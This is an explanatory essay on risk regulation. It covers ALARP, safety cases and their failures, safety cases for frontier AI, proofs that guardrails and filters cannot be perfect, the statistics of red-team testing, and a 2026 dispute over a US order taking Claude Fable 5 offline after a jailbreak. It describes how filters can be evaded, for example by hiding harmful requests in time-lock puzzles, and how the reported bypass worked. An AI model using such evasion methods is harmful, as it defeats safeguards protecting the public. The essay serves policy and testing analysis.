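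HSE's own illustrations can mislead readers who forget about probability. *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is "obviously proportionate". But if that explosion were as unlikely as the one in the worked example, preventing the deaths would be worth only about £50,000, or £500,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. Even with that factor, a company would have to spend the million only if the explosion were likelier than about 1 in 50,000 a year. That isn't obvious, because most people can't judge such small probabilities by intuition.

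Rules also govern what counts as a cost. A company can't argue that it is too poor to take a precaution, because the test is the same for struggling and rich firms. It can't use the price of a luxury version when a standard one would do. It also has to subtract what the measure would save it, such as lower repair bills, because HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* compares the benefits with the net sacrifice.

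### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought Britain was wrong to weigh workers' safety against cost. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure safety "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble stated that safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". In 2005 the Commission took Britain to the EU's highest court.

In the European Court of Justice case *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission accepted that no employer can make a workplace absolutely safe. But it argued that employers should be responsible for any harm that occurs, except in freak events that no amount of care could have prevented. Under British law, an employer who had done everything reasonably practicable was not liable.

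Britain replied that the directive created a duty to provide a safe workplace and left each country to decide who should pay for accidents. It also argued that its own system was strict. Employers faced automatic criminal liability with one narrow defence, and they couldn't insure against a conviction as they could against a claim for damages.

The court sided with Britain. It found that nothing in the directive required employers to be liable without fault, and it held that the Commission had not proved that the British clause fell short. The second finding is only a weak endorsement of the clause, because the judges said the Commission hadn't properly explained what an employer's duty consisted of, apart from liability after an accident. The barrister Brent McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, put the result down to the lack of a clear argument based on evidence. Stewart (2007), in *The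 Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity". The court established that ALARP is lawful, but did not decide whether it protects people as well as a stricter rule would.

According to HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), Britain had 1.1 workplace deaths per 100,000 workers in 2003, against an EU average of 2.5. Countries also differ in how they inspect workplaces and record accidents, so this doesn't prove that ALARP was the reason for Britain's lower rate. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that a safety rule must be weak if it considers cost.

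### Safety cases and Piper Alpha

When a company runs something unusual and very dangerous, an inspector with a checklist may not know what to look for. Regulators of such industries often require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company writes it because it knows the system best, and the regulator or an independent expert reviews it. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, but it became widely known because of a disaster in the North Sea.

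On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died, many from smoke while they waited in the living quarters to be rescued. The government asked a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to investigate. He found that an official had inspected the platform only weeks earlier, but too superficially to test its safety well.

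In his 1990 report, Cullen blamed the regulatory system as well as the operator. The offshore rules specified equipment in detail, and an operator could follow them without considering how a fire might spread across the platform. He recommended that every operator write a safety case identifying the major hazards and showing that it had controlled them, and that the crew would have a refuge where they could survive a fire until they could escape. He wanted the safety cases reviewed by HSE rather than the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, and under regulations made in 1992 an operator can't run a platform until HSE has accepted its safety case.

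A company usually has to show in a safety case that its risks are ALARP. HSE's guidance for chemical sites reduces this to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator answers the first by listing possible measures, and must then either adopt each one that looks reasonable or show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate. An inspector can then challenge the decision on a specific measure.

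### How safety cases fail

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. Everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a record of what they already knew. BAE handed it over with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified, and neither the ministry nor QinetiQ noticed. Part of the problem was that the document was long and looked thorough.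 Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents called "risk cases", a name meant to remind authors to look for danger instead of reassurance, but the ministry did not adopt the name.

A simpler reason for distrust is that the company supplies the estimates. In HSE's explosion example, an operator who put the chance at 1 in a million a year instead of 1 in 100,000 would cut the required spending from £93,000 to £9,300. Nobody can check such a figure by watching the plant. HSE gave its inspectors two quick methods for making their own rough estimates, but warned that these also involve considerable uncertainty. HSE's insistence on good practice regardless of the estimate is a better protection, but only in industries old enough to have good practice.

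ALARP is weakest when nobody knows the probability of an accident. Engineers can often estimate how likely a pump is to fail from records of thousands of pumps, but they can't do that for something new. HSE becomes more cautious as uncertainty grows, paying less attention to how likely an accident is and more to how bad it could be. It also refuses to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, although it accepts that a long and thorough search that finds nothing may be some evidence of safety.

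This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to judgement. A company and a regulator who disagree about how cautious to be can't settle it with the *Edwards* test, because they have no estimate of the risk to weigh against the effort of reducing it. An AI safeguard may also become easier to beat once somebody has read its safety case, a problem that doesn't arise with the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant.

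### Safety cases for AI models

Several AI researchers nonetheless think safety cases suit AI because the field has few settled standards. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest that a developer should write one before a major decision such as releasing a model. An independent party would review it, and the company's board or a regulator would decide. The reader should assume the model is unsafe unless the argument persuades them otherwise, so the developer bears the burden of proof, as the defendant does under section 40.

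In their sketch, a safety case would describe the model, who can use it and its safeguards. It would then set an objective, such as keeping the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million a year. The argument would be that the model couldn't cause such an event even if it tried. Experts would define the abilities that would make it dangerous, and test results would show that it lacks them, with some allowance for users finding better ways to draw out its abilities over the following year. A model that improved beyond that allowance would need a new safety case.

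The 1-in-10-million figure is only an illustration, but it is close to British practice. HSE's limit for an accident killing 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Its chemical guidance assumes that the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, which gives 1 in 100,000 for an accident killing 1,000. It puts the broadly acceptable level a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10 million. By this standard the target is reasonable for a single industrial site. But a chemical company can build its estimate from the failure rates of valves and alarms, and an AI developer has nothing comparable. A developer could write "1 in 10 million" in a safety case, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that the risk was that low rather than 1 in 10,000.

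An argument from inability also works only while a model can't do much harm. Once a model is capable enough to need strong safeguards, as Fable 5 was, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do.

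Developers and governments took up the idea quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute began drafting templates in 2024. Safety engineers then began to examine the results. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York, a long-standing centre of research on safety cases, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but not most of the method.

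Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and revise it until they scrap the system. Most AI versions begin when the model is finished, and their argument for releasing it is that tests found nothing wrong. The critics point out that an aircraft is safe because thousands of design decisions made a crash less likely, not because it passed its tests. An AI safety case modeled on aviation's would also cover what the developer put in the training data, how it trained the model, and what it will do when something goes wrong after release.

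They have a point, and the Nimrod shows what can happen when people write the argument after they have made up their minds. But the comparison with aircraft overstates how well AI developers understand their products. An engineer can explain why a thicker spar makes a wing stronger, while a developer who changes the training data often has to test the finished model to find out what effect the change had. So even a safety case that covered the whole process would rely more on testing than an aircraft's does.

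Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms what its authors already believed. They think Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had much the same worry when he argued that safety cases would harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that gathering evidence about risks is what a proper safety case is for. This is true of good safety cases, but Greenblatt's objection is more about the ones companies are likely to write. A developer under commercial pressure to release a model has at least as much reason to reassure itself as BAE had.

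Some of their objections are more technical. They found a template in which a claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested on test results, with no argument for why those results supported it. A reviewer would have to guess whether the tests were relevant. They also question definitions that count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. They ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches the billions. An ordinary safety engineer would record the fault first and then estimate how much harm it could do.

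Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for deciding how much of the remaining risk a developer may accept. They notice that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the harm seems to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, because a developer can release a model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. But ALARP compares the cost of a measure with the harm it prevents, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. A developer that treated the harm as literally infinite could never stop adding safeguards, and would in effect be under a zero-risk standard. To avoid this, somebody has to put a finite value on the harm or choose a probability small enough to ignore. The paper leaves that choice to regulators, users and developers.

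## What proofs and tests can show about an AI safeguard

People who call a perfect AI safeguard impossible may mean that nobody can build one, or that nobody could show they had. Computer scientists have published proofs about what developers can build. Testers rely mostly on statistics, which limit what they can show more than many test reports suggest.

### The NIST proof

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. To prove this, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency, adapted Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

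The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with a policy that classes some prompts as unacceptable and a "checker" that stands for all of an AI system's guardrails. The checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. Vassilev first assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone could always make a longer one by adding harmless words.

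The argument concerns statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is more than *n* bits long". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true of all but finitely many of them.

Suppose the checker could verify one of these statements, with *n* set at a trillion. A program could then try every prompt with every possible proof, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof, and print the prompt it applies to. The number one trillion takes only 40 bits to write, and the rest of the program, including the checker, might take 100 billion bits. So a program of about 100 billion bits would print a prompt that supposedly needs more than a trillion bits. This contradiction means the checker can't verify any of these statements, although infinitely many of them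 are true.

Vassilev's version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, is weaker. A program can print any prompt by containing a copy of it, so no short prompt needs a very long program. If *n* is large enough, the statement is false for every prompt the model accepts. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker never accepts the false statement, but the checker has not missed a true statement.

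Applying the theorem to jailbreaks has a bigger problem. The checker can't verify a truth about how long a program must be to print a prompt, but a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that truth. Vassilev even defines unacceptable prompts as the ones that the policy blocks. A guardrail that blocked everything would be finite, and no prompt would get past it. NIST's announced conclusion can therefore hold only for guardrails that have to let harmless prompts through, and the proof doesn't include that requirement.

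The conclusion may still be right for any useful model. Vassilev also argues that guardrails have to judge what people mean, and that human language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to do this reliably. For example, a question about how burglars open safes could come from a novelist or a burglar. This observation about language is more persuasive than the theorem, though it isn't a proof.

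### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The paper assumes that the filter must accept nearly all harmless prompts, can't see the model's internal workings, and runs much faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run, and someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as smaller than the model they protect.

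The proof also assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them. One design uses repeated squaring. A small example is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 at each step. Most people would have to do all ten squarings in order, but whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which reduces the calculation to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous numbers whose factors are very hard to find. Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles are secure, but some newer designs rest on problems that researchers expect will be hard even for quantum computers.

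In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and makes the result look like an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and act on the request, but the filter doesn't. Without solving it, the filter can't distinguish this prompt from innocent ones, so it has to block both or neither.

This shows that fast filters fail for some models, but not that they fail for all. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and follows any instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues concede that it is contrived, but say that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. In 2016, for example, thieves stole over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain using a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that any commercial model has this weakness.

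A developer can also screen the model's answers, which is easy if harmful ones are easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues prove that answer filters can fail too, but only where the harm isn't apparent from reading the answer; their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. An answer filter might therefore still catch explicit dangerous instructions after a prompt filter had missed the request.

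Giving the filter more computing power doesn't always help. Ball and colleagues' result on filtering answers holds even for filters that run longer than the model. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model sharing a secret key with an attacker can defeat any prompt filter that has realistic computing power. They leave open whether a filter could succeed by using the model's internal workings, and their theorems don't cover measures that act later, such as closing an attacker's account.

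Neither proof establishes how much time or money an attacker needs to bypass a safeguard. Finding a prompt that defeats it might take an afternoon, or it might take more money than any criminal has, and both cases are consistent with the theorems. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find such a prompt. He advises developers to keep searching for weaknesses, fix them quickly and limit the damage from successful attacks, until finding new attacks costs more than attackers can afford. The impossibility results are therefore an argument against a rule that demands perfection, but a regulator can't use them to choose between a weak safeguard and a strong one.

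### What 300 clean tests establish

Even if somebody built a perfect safeguard, testing could not show that it was perfect. Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of harmful requests, and testers try *n* requests chosen independently. The chance that it blocks them all is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean result is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, statisticians can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result they call the rule of three.

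| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this still allows per billion harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

More tests lower the limit, but no number of tests brings it to zero.

Drug companies have the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging evidence on drug safety, says regulators require the rule of three here. The rule counts only failures that somebody notices, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. AI testers should ask this too, because they often use another AI model to identify harmful answers, and that model can miss some.

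*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. One popular set has 520. A model that fails once in 1,000 harmful requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% chance. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rare failures.

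But Kaur argues against dismissing these tests, because they work well for common failures. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model fails on 1% of harmful requests or only 0.5%. If the model passes all 520 tests, the odds of the lower rate rise about 14-fold. If the regulator is instead deciding between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises the odds of the lower rate only 1.3-fold.

Test prompts are also rarely independent. Researchers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each template has 25 versions and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

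A clean result also applies only to requests like the ones tested. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent attackers' requests. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to find that out, and Kaur knows of no public one.

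### Why the rule fails against attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent and that each has the same chance of breaking the safeguard. When an attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, the attempts depend on each other, and the chance of success may rise. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one test, even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts. A second test needs a different attacker who starts afresh.

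Anthropic reported that its outside bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. If each hour were an independent test, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 3 in 1,000, or one universal jailbreak every 333 hours. So even on that generous assumption, the result can't rule out a rate at which a second bounty of the same size would have a 95% chance of finding one.

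The hours weren't independent, so the real limit is looser. Anthropic announced the hours but not the number of campaigns, so suppose, for illustration, that 20 people each worked separately for 50 hours. The exact formula, which is slightly more accurate than 3/*n* for so few tests, gives an upper limit of 14%. A 21st tester of similar skill could therefore have up to a 14% chance of success. If a hundred such people each had a 14% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

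The formula can't account for a more skilled attacker, who could do better still, as the UK's AI Security Institute seems to have done. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that testing before launch, including the government's and the company's own, totaled thousands of hours. It still predicts that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

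A failed campaign to break a safeguard can still be strong evidence that the safeguard is strong, if the testers are good. Suppose a team would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguard is strong rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence when the failure rate in question is one in 1,000. But if the team would break even the strong safeguard 85% of the time, its failure raises the odds only 1.5 times.

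When testers fail to break a safeguard, a laboratory can judge how much that shows only if it has also tried them on a model it knows they should be able to break. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers break them. If Anthropic had published that rate for its bounty, outsiders could have learned more from it than from the number of hours testers spent.

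Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found a way to forecast rare failures without running millions of tests. A model that refuses a request may still have a small chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each request, then extrapolate from the ten highest chances to a much larger number of requests. With 900 requests, they forecast the highest chance among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

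The method extends a test's results to up to a thousand times as many requests, which is useful for a model that will handle billions of them, but it underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt, so it doesn't help much with the attackers developers worry about most.

### Why a crash test predicts more

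Regulators let car makers sell a car design after crash-testing only a few cars. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because engineers understand the forces in a crash. They can expect a car that protects its passengers at 100 kilometres an hour to protect them at 60 too. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, has no comparable theory of what makes a model refuse, so a model that refuses one request may comply with another that looks easier to refuse.

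Researchers tested 11 models on 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as formatting. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between versions, and for one it varied by 20 points. This is worrying because such details should not affect a safety score.

The models were fairly small and lacked the extra classifiers that protect a product like Fable 5. An AI model also judged the answers, and its mistakes may account for some of the variation. The finding still shows that a single score can be misleading and testers should vary the wording of their requests.

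Stanovsky and colleagues go too far in concluding that regulators shouldn't rely on such tests at all. Regulators can approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands because the patients in a trial resemble the patients who will take the drug, so the statistics can partly make up for the missing theory. But someone attacking an AI model looks for requests unlike the ones tested. Predicting how the model will respond to those takes either a causal theory or testers who search as hard as the attacker does, and at the moment only the testers are available.

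Their alternative is to require human oversight for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, and clear warnings for the rest. That makes sense when the danger is a mistake by the model, but it does little against misuse, because the person overseeing the model may be the one trying to misuse it.

### How many harmless requests a strict filter blocks

A demand for no misses also affects people who mean no harm, because harmful requests are rare. If 10 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will catch all 10 about nine times out of ten. But it will also block about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests will be harmful.

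The developer can miss fewer harmful requests by lowering the score at which the classifier blocks a request. This also blocks more harmless requests, and how many more depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. The table assumes that the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width, placed so that the first row matches the example.

| Share of harmful requests missed | How often one gets through | Harmless requests blocked per million |
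|---|---|---|
| 1% | once in 10 million requests | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | once in 100 million | 59,000 |
| 0.01% | once in a billion | 175,000 |
| 0.001% | once in 10 billion | 349,000 |
| None | never | all of them |

Moving from the first row to the second blocks about 49,000 more harmless requests per million and stops 0.09 more harmful ones, or roughly 550,000 harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped. The next step blocks about 13 million for each. If the harmful request would have helped somebody make a biological weapon, blocking even 13 million harmless ones might be justified. If it involved a minor software flaw that other models can also find, even the first step blocks too many. A zero-risk standard would require the last row in both cases.

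Real scores won't follow neat bell curves, and a better classifier would reduce both kinds of error by separating the two groups more. But the trade-off still occurs in practice. After the US government's order in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A developer can make each false positive less disruptive. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, so the user usually gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic could therefore accept a stricter filter than a company that could only refuse.

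### How jailbreaks differ from chemical residues

A rule that allows no jailbreaks would become stricter as testing improved, without being amended, just as the Delaney Clause did. It would also penalise careful developers, because those who test thoroughly will have more violations to report than those who barely test. But jailbreaks differ from chemical residues in food in other ways, and most of these differences make a test that finds no jailbreaks less reassuring than one that finds no residues.

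Chemists usually know how small a trace their test can detect, so when it finds nothing, any residue is probably below that level. Red-teamers who find nothing can't set a similar limit on how serious a missed jailbreak could be. It might work only in narrow cases or defeat the safeguard entirely. Chemists also check their methods by adding a known amount of the substance to a sample and testing for it. The closest equivalent in red-teaming is to check whether red-teamers can find a known weakness in a model.

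Solvent residues also don't adapt to testing, so a good sample of this year's coffee is a reasonable guide to next year's if the process stays the same. Attackers, however, study a safeguard and look for whatever its testers overlooked.

The most serious difference is how quickly one failure can spread. A trace of a carcinogen in one bottle doesn't increase the amount in any other bottle. But once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can copy it the same day, and a safeguard that failed once in a million attempts may start to fail on almost every one. Vassilev warns that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system usually soon exploit it in other systems that share it. An agency can expect a one-in-a-million cancer risk to stay about the same while people's exposure does. Because a safeguard's failure rate can rise so suddenly, the case for ignoring a small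 rate is weaker for AI than for food.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update the safeguard for every user at once, whereas a food company can't remove an additive from people who have already eaten it. The developer can't do this for a model that people have downloaded. When it can update the safeguard, the harm from a jailbreak depends heavily on how long the jailbreak works before the developer notices and fixes it. The number of tests a safeguard passes before release can't measure that time.

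## The 2026 US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide to comply with a US government order, which officials issued after researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards. Officials reportedly then demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. But they withdrew the order after 18 days in return for a fix to one known technique and promises about future models. Most accounts of the dispute come from the two parties or anonymous people close to them.

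### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic first shared Mythos in April with a limited group of organisations, warning that the model's skill at finding software flaws made it too risky to distribute widely (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5, released on Tuesday 9 June, was the first Mythos-class model available to everyone, and it relied on safeguards to restrict that skill.

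The government had tested Fable before the launch. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Commerce Department's review found no significant concerns. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had approved the release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says only that it didn't object. It isn't clear what approval would have meant, because the executive order that set up this testing a week earlier made it voluntary and created no licence to grant or refuse.

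On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Anthropic's models could be jailbroken. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to sabotage the launch. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

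At about 1 p.m. on Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. They cited a national security threat but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence to export either model or to let any foreign national use it, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night.

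According to an expert Reuters consulted, Lutnick used a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had never used before. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because people use these models remotely and the export regulations don't control remote access. Anthropic complied, so the question was never settled.

The order was an odd response to a jailbreak. As written, it left Americans free to use Fable 5 with the weakness still in place, and a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order makes more sense as a response to foreign access, and Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Axios reports that about two weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls because a global telecoms company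 had access to Mythos. According to the White House, that company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic revoked the access without needing a threat. Anthropic says officials never mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. The jailbreak may therefore have been only part of the reason for the order.

### The officials' case

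David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, gave the fullest public version of the government's case on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks said that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that only guardrails separated the public's model from that weapon. He said a partner trusted by both sides had then got past the guardrails, and he thought it hard to deny that such a bypass was serious. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused.

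Officials also consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings, and a White House official told Cai and Haslett that they felt they had "proof". Another senior official, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

Officials had a credible warning about an unusually capable model, and they couldn't establish in an afternoon how far the bypass went. A short interruption would annoy customers, but a successful attack on a bank or a power grid would be much worse. This argument for the order doesn't require safeguards to be perfect, and anyone who accepts Anthropic's description of Mythos should find it at least reasonable.

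Explaining why the government had singled out one company, an official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official says the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

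The case for the order is weakest on what the bypass gave an attacker. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Nobody who has described Amazon's findings in detail supports this claim.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Both accounts could be largely true, since Anthropic seems to have declined to withdraw the model in response to an unexplained warning, which is different from declining to repair it.

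### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown that the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic later backed this up with tests, reporting on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, Amazon's technique would have given an attacker nothing that other models couldn't provide.

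Anthropic's broader argument was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer that way. There was evidence for this concern. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A universal jailbreak is a more serious failure than any Anthropic admitted in Fable, yet GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June.

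The company wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing special, but they don't show that the technique can't produce anything worse. To find that out, somebody would have to try the technique on tasks that Mythos can do and weaker models can't.

Anthropic also described the finding as a borderline case inside its safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that Fable blocks as a precaution. But in July it published a detailed list of what its classifiers should block, which put developing exploits in a more dangerous category, alongside breaking into systems. Most of what Amazon obtained looks like routine defensive work, though the exploit demonstration arguably went further, even if weaker models could have written it.

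### What outside experts said

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and helped the Defense Department create its bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, so she wasn't a neutral reviewer. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions any normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). She also warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The administration replied by calling her a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address what she said about the report.

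On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. More than 80 security executives and experts signed it at first, and nearly 150 had signed two days later. They argued that other models, including a Chinese one, could do what Amazon had gotten Fable to do.

Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, distinguishes finding a flaw from attacking with it in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Amazon's technique let Fable write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real, which defenders use to understand and repair it. Only the Mythos models could turn these into fully autonomous attacks. People also couldn't give Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and ask for all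 its security bugs. Stamos added that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

Many of the signatories use AI models to defend their own systems, so they had a stake in getting Fable back. One worked for Nvidia, for example, which was among about 200 firms with access to Mythos. But the signatories would also have to deal with the attacks if Fable had become a weapon, which makes their lack of alarm more persuasive.

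Two weeks after the order, CNAS described the jailbreak's severity as still contested, without taking a side, and blamed the lack of any standing process to handle such reports. It wanted government experts to reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and match the response to the danger. The Commerce Department's own laboratory, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could have done this, and it already had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release. CAISI could probably have checked within a few days whether older models gave the same answers.

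### What officials said they wanted

In the first week, officials and people close to them described several ways to end the dispute. On 15 June, a US official quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said patching the one jailbreak could be enough. Two days later, officials told WIRED that the guardrails had to be impossible to circumvent.

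| Date in June | What would end the restrictions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The government hardens its own security systems | Axios |
| 13 | Anthropic patches the jailbreak | Tom's Hardware |
| 15 | Patching the jailbreak could be enough | The Irish Times |
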